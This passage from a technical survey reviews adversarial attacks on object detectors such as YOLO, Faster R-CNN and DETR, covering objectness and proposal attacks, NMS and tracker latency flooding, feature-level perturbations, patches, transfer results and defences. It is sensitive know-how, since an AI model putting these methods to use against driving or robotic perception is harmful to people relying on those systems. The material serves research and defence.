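On COCO_traffic, the ten-step attack on objectness reduced accuracy 13 times as much as the same attack on the class term. At a budget of 2/255, the objectness attack already reduced accuracy by 37.55 points, while the attacks on the box and class terms each reduced it by less than 0.2. Adding the box and class terms to the objectness attack did not make it stronger. The extra steps strengthened the objectness attack considerably but barely changed the other two, which seem to stop improving early.

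Choi and Tian suggest that classification and localisation depend heavily on the objectness estimate. If a box's objectness is too low, the detector discards it, even if its predicted class and position are accurate. They also observed many false detections in the attacked images. An objectness attack can produce these by raising the objectness score of empty boxes.

The formulas suggest another reason. The class term in YOLOv4 adds up errors only over boxes that the training rules assign to a real object, while the objectness term covers every box in the image. An attack on the class term is therefore not directly optimized to change the spare boxes around the same object, and one of these can still detect it. Changing the thousands of boxes on empty road also has no direct effect on the class term.

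Attacks on the box term are at a further disadvantage because Choi and Tian counted a detection as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5. A box that shifts by a fifth of its width, like the stop sign's in the earlier example, still passes. A stricter threshold would probably make the box attack look more harmful.

Choi and Tian also compared gradient directions by generating many attacked versions of one KITTI image and plotting them with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions. The versions from the box term and the class term formed separate groups, and the objectness group overlapped both. They argue from this that an objectness attack is more likely to damage all three outputs at once. The plot is weak evidence compared with the accuracy figures, because it covers a single image and t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably.

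These results do not show that class scores are robust in general. DAG used only class scores and destroyed nearly all detections in Faster R-CNN, and TOG's mislabelling attack reduced YOLOv3's mAP to about 3. Both attacks push toward a specific wrong label, though TOG also includes the other loss terms. The 3.58 points measure the effect of simply raising YOLOv4's class loss, which is a poor way to attack its labels.

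Choi and Tian used adversarial training as a defence. For each batch of images, they computed a single-step attack from each of the three loss terms with a budget of 4/255, kept the one that raised the total loss most, and trained on it together with the clean images. They then tested with the ten-step objectness attack at the same budget. On COCO_traffic, mAP under attack rose from 22.17 to 34.77. Training on attacks against the total loss reached 34.58, so selecting the strongest of three attacks gained very little on that dataset.

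On KITTI, the selection scheme raised mAP under attack from 28.43 to 42.26, but training on objectness attacks alone reached 49.43. Choi and Tian suspect that the class and box gradients conflict more on KITTI, so that training against one weakens the defence against the other. They do not report the defended detectors' accuracy on clean images, so any loss caused by the defence is unknown. When attacked, even the best defended detector on COCO_traffic keeps only about half of the original clean accuracy.

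In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) again use the sum of all three terms, but change only pixels inside the boxes that the detector currently reports. They criticise Choi and Tian's method for ignoring individual boxes, which they say puts noise in the wrong places when an image contains several objects. Their attack runs the detector again after every step and stops when no boxes remain or the image has changed too much. They report success rates of up to 100% with full access to detectors including YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN. The restriction suits an attacker who wants objects to vanish, but it excludes the background, where false objects could appear.

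### Attacks on the region proposals

In Faster R-CNN, an object without a good proposal never reaches the second stage. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked the region proposal network directly with a method called R-AP. At every step, the attack selects the proposals that overlap a real object by an IoU of more than 0.1 and have a score above 0.4. It then lowers the sum of two losses over them:

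L_label = Σⱼ log sⱼ

L_shape = Σⱼ [ (Δxⱼ − τ)² + (Δyⱼ − τ)² + (Δwⱼ − τ)² + (Δhⱼ − τ)² ]

Here sⱼ is the objectness score of proposal j, and the four Δ terms are the corrections the network applies to the anchor's position and size. The label loss pushes the scores down. The shape loss pulls every correction toward τ, a very large value of 100,000, so that the box no longer fits the object.

The shape loss matters because Faster R-CNN selects proposals by rank. A proposal whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.3 still reaches the second stage if it remains in the top 300. If its box has also moved off the object, the second stage receives the wrong part of the image.

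However, the two losses have very different weights. The derivative of the label loss with respect to a proposal's raw score is 1 − sⱼ, which is never more than 1 and is close to 0 for the most confident proposals. The derivative of the shape loss with respect to a correction is about −200,000. If these settings are taken literally, the shape loss determines almost the whole direction of each step.

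Li and colleagues limit the overall size of R-AP's perturbation by requiring a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of at most about 8 brightness levels. On 3,000 COCO images, the attack reduced the mAP of Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone from 59.2 to 5.1 at an IoU of 0.5. With four other backbones, mAP fell to between 10.5 and 17.3. Gaussian noise lowered mAP by less than one point on every detector.

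Li and colleagues attacked the region proposal network because many detectors contain one, and they hoped to attack all of them without knowing the rest of their structure. Their results only partly support this. The perturbation that made the VGG-16 version nearly useless lowered the mAP of a version with a ResNet-50 backbone only from 59.5 to 47.9. The two region proposal networks have the same design but different weights and different input feature maps. Adding up the perturbations from all five backbones worked better on R-FCN, which none of them had targeted, and lowered its mAP from 60.1 to 47.0.

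R-AP also depends on the exact size of the input. When Chow and colleagues computed R-AP perturbations for a 600-pixel Faster R-CNN, mAP fell to 4.78, but it recovered to 53.21 when they resized the attacked images to 700 pixels. TOG's much stronger perturbations remained effective after the same resizing, with an mAP of 6.84.

Newer detectors often have no region proposal network to attack. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, argue that attacks tied to proposals, anchors or NMS fail to carry over to designs such as Deformable DETR. Their method, LGP, uses only the raw boxes and scores that any detector produces before post-processing. It assigns each object a fixed number of boxes, some with the best overlap and some with the highest scores, so that objects with few boxes don't drop out of the attack. After each step, LGP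 finds the boxes that best match the original ones and pushes their shape, location and class toward background. It worked on all sixteen detectors they tried and reduced TOOD's mAP to 5.9 at an IoU of 0.5. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's particular design but still needs its gradients.

### Flooding non-maximum suppression

Some attacks on objectness are designed to delay the detector's output. NMS compares candidate boxes in pairs, so if no box overlaps another enough to delete it, n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 200 million for 20,000. Boxes that overlap heavily require fewer comparisons, because NMS deletes many of them early. An attacker can therefore cause the longest delay with many small boxes spread over the image.

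Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, describe the running time as constant up to a certain number of boxes and quadratic beyond it. Calculating the overlaps limits the speed on Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots and vehicles. Desktop graphics cards calculate faster, but most of the time goes into moving data between the card and the main processor.

An early attack of this kind, Phantom Sponges, adds false boxes and shrinks them to reduce their overlap. It also includes a loss that preserves the original detections, so that a drop in accuracy does not reveal the attack. Overload (2023) focuses on raising the confidence of as many boxes as possible. On a Jetson NX, it increased the average processing time of YOLOv5s to 13.0 times the normal value of about 16.4 milliseconds for a typical image. For more than 90% of the images, over 20,000 false boxes out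 of a possible 25,200 entered NMS.

These attacks are closely related to TOG's fabrication attack. Wang and colleagues compared the network's outputs under the *Overload* loss with its outputs under an attack on the ordinary objectness loss. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.875 and 0.95 for most images. The similarity between *Overload* and an attack on the class loss was at most about 0.2. They also found that false objects appear in the background first and need less perturbation there than on real objects.

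They used both findings in a defence that trains the detector on objectness attacks and gives extra weight to the background. The defence raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 images per second on a Jetson Orin NX, above the 30 they take as the standard for real-time use.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey, reports results for an attack called Groundswell on YOLOv5s. On a desktop graphics card, the strongest setting increased the number of candidates nearly 190-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, but the total time only by a factor of 2.7, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. Only 18% of the original detections survived, so this version would probably be noticed. A milder setting preserved 64% of them and took 24.0 milliseconds.

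EVADE, an independent re-evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues, tested four published attacks, including Phantom Sponges and Overload, on 15 YOLO models. None of the attacks transferred to another YOLO version or even to another size of the same version. The perturbations meant to work on any image failed when the dataset changed. EVADE also timed NMS alone on seven hardware platforms, using artificial numbers of boxes. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, no attainable number of boxes made it exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

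On an ordinary processor, the delay depended mainly on the detector's limit on candidate boxes. YOLOv5 passes up to 25,000 boxes to NMS, and attacks on it could cause delays of 2 seconds. YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000, which kept the delay below 500 milliseconds. This conclusion rests partly on calculation, because Monteuuis and colleagues did not time every attack on every platform.

A limit on the number of detections reduces the work of NMS only if it applies before NMS. The widely used Ultralytics software keeps at most 300 detections, but it discards the rest after NMS has processed them. EVADE's main recommendation was to lower this limit to 10, which reduced the number of boxes reported under attack from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8. Gu and colleagues point out that this reduction does not show that NMS had less work to do. The lower limit does protect whatever component receives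 the detections next.

### Detectors without NMS

Some recent YOLO versions, like DETR, do not use NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 still evaluate a dense grid of 8,400 positions, but they are trained to give only one high score per object. RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR, uses 300 object queries. All three perform the same calculations for an empty road and a crowded one, so raising the scores changes the detections but not the running time. In 2024, Wang and colleagues still considered such designs far too slow for small devices.

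In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin. The smallest YOLOv10 model and a tracker together took about 6 milliseconds per image under the weakest attack. The detector's own running time stayed within 1% of normal under every attack they tried.

The tracker was more vulnerable. A tracker links detections from one video frame to the next so that each car keeps its identity. It compares every known object with every new detection, so 10 known objects require 70 comparisons with 7 detections and 400 with 40. False objects also stay in its memory for some time, which adds work on later frames.

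TrackFlood exploits this with a two-term loss. One term approximates the number of boxes above the detection threshold with a smooth function, because a plain count has no useful gradient. The other rewards distance between the boxes, since neighbouring false boxes may merge into one track. The attack computes a single perturbation per detector in advance and adds it to every frame. The table gives the total time for detector and tracker as a multiple of the normal time, for two common trackers.

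| Detector | ByteTrack, 8/255 | ByteTrack, 32/255 | OC-SORT, 8/255 | OC-SORT, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | 1.47 | 6.90 | 2.11 | 13.54 |
| YOLO26-n | 1.18 | 3.10 | 1.37 | 5.09 |
| RT-DETR-l | 1.09 | 1.90 | 1.11 | 2.19 |

At 8/255, neither tracker missed the deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame with any detector. At 32/255, YOLOv10-n with OC-SORT missed it on every frame, but that perturbation is four times the usual budget and much easier to see. The low multiples for RT-DETR partly reflect its slower network, which takes most of the total time. In a separate run at 8/255 on crowded scenes, RT-DETR's detections rose from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame and the tracker alone took 2.2 times as long, a larger slowdown than with either YOLO model.

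Gu and colleagues also compared the optimised perturbation with random noise on six frames. YOLOv10 averaged 7.5 detections per frame without a perturbation, 7.3 and 7.7 with two kinds of noise at 8/255, and 10.5 with the optimised perturbation. Six frames are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result agrees with the larger experiments on how noise affects accuracy.

Their defence limits the number of detections that enter the tracker. With a limit of 10 per frame, the total time for RT-DETR under attack fell to 1.01 times normal, but the tracker received only 42% of the detections on clean images. For YOLO26, which reports fewer objects, a limit of 5 reduced the slowdown to 1.03 and kept 67%. The test did not include an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows the limit could try to give false objects higher scores than real ones, so that the false objects fill the limit and the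 tracker runs on time but misses the real objects.

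## Attacks on intermediate features in convolutional detectors

The attacks in the previous sections all compute their loss from a detector's output boxes and scores. An attacker with full access can instead compute the loss from the activations in the backbone's feature maps. This is called a feature-targeted attack. Because this loss may not involve the detection head, the attacker needs another way to choose which activations to change. The attacks below differ mainly in how they make that choice.

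### From an activation back to the pixels

A backbone works in stages of decreasing resolution, and each stage outputs a feature map with a height, a width and a number of channels. Each channel holds the responses of one learned filter at every position. Let Fⱼ(x) be the j-th activation of a chosen layer for the image x. The simplest feature loss is the squared distance between the activations of the attacked image x′ and those of the original:

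L = Σⱼ (Fⱼ(x′) − Fⱼ(x))²

Its gradient with respect to the pixels follows from the chain rule:

∇L = Σⱼ 2 (Fⱼ(x′) − Fⱼ(x)) · ∇Fⱼ(x′)

The gradient calculation starts at the chosen layer and runs back through the earlier layers to the image, so it does not involve the later layers. The attacker then takes the same clipped steps as in PGD.

Suppose one activation is 2x₁ − x₂, and the pixels x₁ and x₂ have the values 15 and 10, so the activation is 20. With a step size of 3, the attacker can lower it to 11 by decreasing x₁ to 12 and increasing x₂ to 13. A real activation depends on thousands of pixels, and the attacker has to choose each step to work for many activations at once.

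The squared-distance loss has two weaknesses. Its gradient is zero when x′ equals x, so the attack has to start from a slightly randomised image. It also weights all activations equally, so the attack can waste part of its perturbation budget on activations that do not affect the head's output.

Attacks on the output change the features too, because the image affects the output only through them. *DetectorDetective*, by Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, presents a tool that displays the feature maps of Faster R-CNN before and after a PGD attack. In a photograph of a kite, the finest map responded only to the kite before the attack. Afterward, it also responded at scattered points across the sky, and the detector reported several objects there. In a photograph of a train, the attack moved the predicted box, but the finest map looked almost unchanged. The clear difference appeared later, in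 the box corrections computed from the coarsest map. These are two hand-picked images, but they suggest that attacks on the output do not always disturb the early features much.

### Suppressing the evidence for an object

One way to find the activations that matter is to trace a detection back through the network. Chen, He and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, used a relevance map for this purpose, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the detector's output. The calculation begins at the output with a relevance value for each class score and distributes it backwards layer by layer. For layers with positive activations, the rule is

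Rₙ = Σₘ ( aₙ w⁺ₙₘ / Σₙ′ aₙ′ w⁺ₙ′ₘ ) · Rₘ

where aₙ is the activation of unit n, w⁺ₙₘ is its weight into unit m of the next layer, with negative weights set to zero, and Rₘ is the relevance of unit m. Suppose a unit with relevance 0.6 reads activations of 4, 2 and 1 with weights 0.5, 1 and −2. The positive contributions are 2, 2 and 0, so the three units receive relevances of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.

Earlier methods for computing relevance maps explained one class score of a classifier. Chen and colleagues extended them to several boxes at once, using the 20 with the highest confidence. Their attack, RAD, uses the resulting map as its loss and changes the pixels at each step to reduce it. The map depends on the activations of every layer, so RAD does not target a single layer. It still needs the detector's head, because the map is computed starting from the class scores. The attack was much weaker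 when it started from the predicted box sizes, leaving a Faster R-CNN that the attacker could not access with an mAP of 32.5, compared with 20.5 for class scores.

RAD takes ten steps within a budget of 16/255. As in DAG, the steps are proportional to the gradient, but RAD scales them so that pixel values change by 2 on average. To improve transfer, RAD also averages the gradient over copies of the image with all pixel values divided by 2, 4 and so on.

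Chen and colleagues computed the perturbations on YOLOv3 for COCO's 5,000 validation images and tested them on nine detectors. The table gives the mAP. The noise column shows the effect of Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 9, together with the effect of resizing the images.

| Detector | Clean | Noise | DAG | RAD without dimmed copies | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (attacked directly) | 33.4 | 31.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
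| SSD, 512 pixels | 29.3 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 18.1 | 14.6 |
| RetinaNet | 38.1 | 31.2 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 40.7 | 31.6 | 23.4 | 20.5 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.8 | 24.3 | 20.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 42.5 | 34.3 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 19.1 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | 45.7 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 22.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | 46.9 | 38.8 | 31.0 | 28.2 | 23.8 |
| EfficientDet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 39.9 | 35.0 |

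RAD and DAG are equally effective against YOLOv3 itself. RAD is clearly stronger on the other eight detectors, but the claim that it more than halves the mAP of all eight is not quite right, since Hybrid Task Cascade keeps 51% of its mAP and EfficientDet keeps 65%. Much of RAD's lead over DAG comes from the dimmed copies. Without them, the lead falls from 6.4 to 2.9 points on Faster R-CNN and from 5.6 to 0.7 points on EfficientDet.

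The noise was somewhat stronger than RAD's perturbations, which had a root-mean-square change of about 6.5 brightness levels. In the noise column, noise and resizing together lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 9.1 points, more than a third of the 23.7 points it lost under RAD. They lowered YOLOv3's score by only 2 points, compared with nearly 33 under RAD. The gap between an optimised perturbation and noise is therefore much narrower on a detector that the attacker did not use to compute the perturbation.

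Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to the relevance maps, which looked alike for different detectors. A perturbation that removes the evidence for a stop sign in one detector should therefore remove it in others. In one photograph, five detectors missed the laptop, keyboard and mouse, and four reported a bed that was not there.

### Adding the features of an absent object

A feature loss can also pull activations toward a chosen target. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, used this to make detectors report an object of a particular class, such as a cat, in images that may contain no objects at all. The attacker supplies a guide image g that shows a cat. The attack then changes the victim image until its features resemble those of the guide:

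L = (1 / HW) · Σᵢ | wᵢᶜ · wᵢˢ · (vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(g)) |²

H and W are the height and width of the feature map, and vᵢ is its i-th channel. Copying the whole guide image would also copy its background, so two weights select the features of the cat. The channel weight wᵢᶜ is the average gradient of the "cat" score with respect to channel i, with negative values set to zero. Activations tend to be larger on objects than on background, so the position weight wᵢˢ is the guide's activation at each position, also with negative values set to zero.

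In a channel with weight 0.8, a position on the cat where the guide's activation is 4 and the victim's is 1 contributes (0.8 × 4 × 3)², or about 92, to the sum. A background position where the guide's activation is 0.1 and the victim's is again 1 contributes only about 0.005. The attack therefore uses almost all of its perturbation budget on the first position.

Zhang and colleagues do not say which layer they apply this loss to. They ran 80 steps with a budget of 16/255 and counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the chosen object with a confidence of at least 0.5. They do not report mAP, which would be a poor measure here because adding one false detection can leave all the others intact. On COCO, the attack succeeded in 42.1% of cases on Faster R-CNN and 99.8% on YOLOv5. On the driving images of BDD100K, the rates were 90.5% and 98.3%, respectively.

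For comparison, Zhang and colleagues adapted TOG to raise the objectness and class score of the chosen object. The adapted attack succeeded in 17.2% of cases on Faster R-CNN but only 0.2% on YOLOv5. They suspect that the gradients of the two scores conflict in YOLOv5, which computes both in the same layer. The original TOG fabricated objects easily on YOLOv3, though it did not have to produce a particular class. The 0.2% may therefore reflect a poor adaptation more than a general weakness of attacks on the output.

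The two weights account for part of the attack's success. The table gives the average success rate over eight COCO classes, with a smaller budget for YOLOv5 because the attack almost always succeeds at the full budget.

| Weights used | Faster R-CNN, 16/255 | YOLOv5, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 90.9 |
| Position only | 29.0 | 94.0 |
| Channel only | 32.0 | 94.8 |
| Both | 42.1 | 96.1 |

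The budget matters more on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv5. At 8/255, the attack on Faster R-CNN succeeds in only 8.0% of cases.

The attack can also produce a single perturbation for many images. On 200 COCO images not used to compute them, such perturbations succeeded in 78.8% of cases on YOLOv5 and 42.6% on Faster R-CNN. When Zhang and colleagues increased the contrast of these perturbations, the outlines of the target objects were recognisable. All of these tests attacked the same network used to compute the perturbation, so they do not show whether the false objects would transfer to other networks.

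### Suppressing objects and amplifying their surroundings

Ding, Chen and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (2024), use neither the head nor a guide image. They rely on the observation that activations are large on objects and close to zero elsewhere. Their attack, OSFD, maximises

L = Σᵢ (1 / Nᵢ) · Σⱼ ( Fᵢⱼ(T(x′)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x) )²

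over all stages i of the backbone, where Nᵢ is the number of activations in a stage. It differs from the simple squared distance in the factor k, which they set to 3, and in T, a random transformation of the attacked image.

The factor k gives the attack a preferred direction. With k = 3, an activation of 5 on an object starts at a distance of 10 from its scaled value of 15. Lowering the activation to 0 increases the squared distance from 100 to 225, while raising it to 10 reduces the squared distance to 25. To increase the distance, the attack therefore lowers large activations on objects. With k = 1, the distance would start at zero, and raising or lowering the activation by the same amount would increase it equally.

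The transformation rotates the image by up to 7 degrees around a point near an object or the image centre, or enlarges it by up to 10%, and then blurs it. This shifts the object slightly relative to the original features. Just outside the original outline, an activation of 2 from the shifted object may line up with an original activation of 0. Multiplying that 0 by three leaves it unchanged, so the loss grows if the activation rises. The attack thus weakens the features on the object and strengthens those around its edge. On the attacked detector, the original box disappears and many false boxes appear nearby. The detector often splits large objects into several smaller boxes.

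Ding and colleagues tested OSFD on 2,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2012 with a budget of 5/255 and 200 steps. All the detectors were trained on COCO. The table gives COCO mAP, multiplied by 100, for perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN. NRDM is an older attack that only maximises the feature distance. NRDM and TOG use random resizing and padding in place of OSFD's transformations.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean | TOG | NRDM | OSFD |
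|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (attacked directly) | ResNet-101 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| VFNet | ResNet-50 | 66.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 59.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 58.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 5.8 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 52.1 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin Transformer | 65.6 | 25.4 | 32.0 | 7.7 |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 71.7 | 33.6 | 35.2 | 14.4 |

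OSFD is the strongest of the three attacks on every detector that it did not attack directly. DETR's encoder and decoder offer almost no protection, since they take features from a convolutional backbone of the same family as the attacked one. The next section covers attacks on the attention in detectors like DETR.

### A patch with no task loss

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers a small part of the image and may change the pixels there without limit. Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Carpet-bombing patch*, computed one from features alone. Their loss adds up the change in each channel of the chosen layers:

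L = Σₗ Σₖ ‖ (fₗ(x_δ)ₖ − fₗ(x)ₖ) ⊙ mₗ ‖₂

Here x_δ is the image with the patch, l indexes layers and k indexes channels. The mask mₗ is 0 under the patch and 1 everywhere else, so changes to the features directly beneath the patch don't affect the loss. The loss uses no boxes, labels or scores, and the attacker doesn't need to know whether the network detects objects or classifies images.

Labarbarie and colleagues tested the patch on YOLOv2 with 416 × 416 pixel images from PASCAL VOC, computing the loss at the last layer of the detector's backbone, Darknet-19. The 100 × 100 pixel patch sat in the top-left corner, where it covered no objects. They discarded detections that overlapped it, so false boxes on the patch did not count. The mAP fell from 72.77 to 59.04, while an earlier patch, optimised against the detector's own output, lowered it to 52.29. The feature loss therefore caused about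 two thirds as much damage without using any information about the task. Patches computed on street scenes and on ImageNet, a large image classification dataset, lowered mAP to 63.10 and 64.33, respectively. They did not test a patch of random pixels, which would have shown how much of the drop in mAP any bright square in the corner would cause.

The same method reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier from 76.06% to 0.69%. The difference is probably because the classifier averages its features over the whole image, so a strong disturbance in one corner affects its single prediction, while a detector predicts each box mainly from nearby features. The patch mostly changed the feature maps in the area around it, which supports this explanation.

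### How much single channels matter

All these attacks change many channels at once, but an attacker could gain by choosing the channels that affect the score most. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of four channels, with weights 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Shifting the first channel by one unit changes the score by 3, while shifting a randomly chosen channel by one unit changes it by (3 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4 = 1.15 on average. Three of the four channels change it by less than this average.

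A channel is vulnerable if small changes to the image can shift it and later layers give it weight. Both conditions matter because the attacker can change channels only by changing pixels. Suppose the first channel has a weight of 3 and the second a weight of 1. If the permitted change to the pixels can shift the first by 0.1 and the second by 1, the second is the better target, since shifting it moves the score by 1 instead of 0.3.

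Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured both effects together in image classifiers. Using only images that the network had classified correctly, they recorded the first convolutional layer's output for the clean and attacked versions of each image. They then replaced a few channels of the clean output with the corresponding attacked ones and ran the rest of the network on the result. If the prediction changed, those channels were enough to cause the error, even though the others were clean. They repeated the swap for every combination of a given number of channels.

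In a ResNet-20 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, swapping one of the first layer's 16 channels lowered accuracy by up to 19%. Of the 560 possible sets of three channels, the worst lowered it by 98%, while most had relatively small effects. In a larger network with 32 channels, swapping some sets of four lowered accuracy by more than 50%. A small network trained only to distinguish the digits 3 and 7 failed seriously only when nearly half of its channels were swapped.

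These figures come from Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Two other attacks on the CIFAR-10 network needed almost all channels to cause a comparable loss of accuracy, so the claim that three channels can break a network depends on the attack. The ranking was more stable, as the sets of channels that changed the class scores most under one attack also did so under the others. The most vulnerable channels tended to have filters with larger weights, which amplify any change in the image. Coppola and Lee treat the larger weights as a possible cause of the vulnerability, but they show only a correlation in three networks.

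Later studies of classifiers have compared selected channels with random ones by switching them off. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) used a score that measures how well a heat map identifies the pixels behind a prediction. On average, 99.5% of the score remained after a random set of channels was removed. For a common type of heat map called Grad-CAM, removing the same number of channels chosen for their support of the prediction left only 39% of the score on VGG-16 and 43% on ResNet-50. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) likewise found that channels concentrated on one part of an object, such as a cat's tail, influenced the predicted class more than other channels did.

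The effect of switching a channel off, however, depends on the value that replaces its activations. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting channels to zero did much less harm than setting them to their average over the training images. An attack changes the activations to values that depend on the perturbation, so its effect may differ from both.

No published study appears to have repeated Coppola and Lee's swap on an object detector with randomly chosen channels as the control. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) comes closest. It found that switching off channels that encode position harmed pedestrian detection more than switching off random ones, but it used no adversarial perturbation. Zhang and colleagues weighted channels in an adversarial attack and raised the attack success rate on Faster R-CNN from 26.3% to 32.0%, but they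 compared their weights with equal weights for all channels, not with random weights.

The results for classifiers may not carry over to detectors. Many detectors use feature maps at several resolutions, so an object whose features fail at one resolution might still be detected at another. A simple experiment to test this would swap a few attacked channels in the backbone, measure mAP, and repeat with random sets of channels of the same size.

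### Do attacks on features transfer better?

An attacker with full access to a detector can reduce its accuracy to nearly zero without using a loss on its intermediate features. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) attacked a detector's final boxes and class scores, along with the image's fine textures, and reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on COCO from 50.98 to 0.38. TOG had reached similar values four years earlier. The main argument for attacking features is therefore transfer to other detectors. Many detectors share a backbone, so a perturbation aimed at its features should depend less on the particular neck and head.

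Attacks on intermediate features appeared soon after the first attacks on detectors. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018) introduced Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), which trains a separate network to produce perturbations quickly enough for video. UEA combines DAG's class loss with a loss on feature maps from several layers, weighted toward regions that contain objects. The feature loss was meant to make the perturbations transfer to detectors of other designs.

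Ding and colleagues computed each attack on four detectors in turn, which allows a more direct comparison. The table gives the average mAP on the seven detectors not used to compute the attack, whose average on clean images is between 62 and 64. FDA, another feature attack, lowers activations above the average across channels and raises those below it. All four attacks in the table use the same random resizing and padding, so the OSFD column shows the effect of OSFD's loss without its special transformations.

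| Attack computed on | TOG (output) | NRDM (features) | FDA (features) | OSFD loss (features) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 37.3 | 27.2 | 32.9 | 15.0 |
| VFNet | 21.5 | 13.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.0 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 12.3 | 12.3 | 43.7 | 8.5 |

The OSFD loss beats the output attack in every row, which is good evidence that a well-chosen feature loss can improve transfer. The table does not support Ding and colleagues' broader claim, based on NRDM's results, that attacking features generally transfers better. NRDM is better than TOG on two of the four detectors, worse on Faster R-CNN and equal on Mask R-CNN. FDA computed on Mask R-CNN hardly transfers, possibly because that detector has a transformer backbone whose activations are distributed differently.

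The random transformations matter at least as much as the loss. OSFD computed on Faster R-CNN left the other detectors with an average score of 3.9 when it used its own transformations, but 19.5 when it used none, which made it a weaker attack than TOG with resizing and padding. RAD showed a similar pattern with its dimmed copies. Varying the image during the calculation makes a perturbation less dependent on the exact network, and an attacker can also do this with an output loss.

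Attacks that have no feature loss also transfer better between detectors with similar backbones. When Ding and colleagues computed TOG on VFNet, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, mAP fell to between 4.6 and 16.8 on the four other detectors with ResNet backbones. It remained between 28.3 and 40.5 on the three without one. Some of the transfer that seems to come from attacking features therefore comes from similar backbones.

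Attacks on output losses can also transfer well across different detector designs. Pham and colleagues computed their perturbations from the detection losses of YOLOv8 and reported success rates of 80% on Faster R-CNN, 84% on RetinaNet and 74% on a detector with a Swin Transformer, compared with 16% for DAG. These figures do not show that their attack is better than OSFD, because success rates are not comparable with mAP and the attack has no fixed budget per pixel.

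The carpet-bombing patch is stronger evidence against the general claim. Labarbarie and colleagues used the same feature loss on the last stage of a ResNet-50 classifier to compute a patch and a faint perturbation of the whole image, then tested each on the smaller ResNet-18.

| | ResNet-50 (attacked directly) | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.06 | 70.14 |
| Faint perturbation | 16.13 | 33.19 |
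| Patch | 0.69 | 62.99 |

The patch mostly failed to transfer, unlike the faint perturbation, although both attacked the same features with the same loss. The patch concentrated its effect on fewer channels. When Labarbarie and colleagues forced it to attack the channels that the faint perturbation had changed most, it still did not transfer better. This suggests that the choice of channels does not determine whether a perturbation transfers. A later section covers whether printed patches transfer between detectors.

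A patch computed on one backbone may not work on another, even when their weights are closely related. In another test, a patch was computed on a Darknet-19 classifier, which was then trained further into the backbone of YOLOv2, with a copy saved every 300 training steps. The patch's effect on the features shrank quickly, and after 600 steps it was no longer strongest in the same channels. A new patch computed for any of the saved copies worked again. The test measured changes in the features, not mAP, but it casts doubt on the assumption that backbones with a shared origin have the same weaknesses.

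Transfer can also depend on where in the detector the attacker applies the loss. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) describes an attack on the losses that DETR computes at its intermediate layers. The attack transferred well to other versions of DETR but only to a limited extent to Faster R-CNN, which has no corresponding losses.

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tests attacks on networks built on publicly released backbones when the attacker knows only which backbone the target uses. The attack uses PGD to maximise the distance between clean and attacked features. The study is not specific to detectors, but the same situation arises whenever a manufacturer trains its own detection head on a public backbone. An output attack would then require a substitute head, whereas a feature attack needs only the downloaded backbone.

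## Attacks on attention in transformer detectors

An attacker with full access to DETR or one of its successors can define a loss on the attention values in the transformer encoder, much as the attacks in the previous section define one on the features of convolutional backbones.

### Self-attention in DETR

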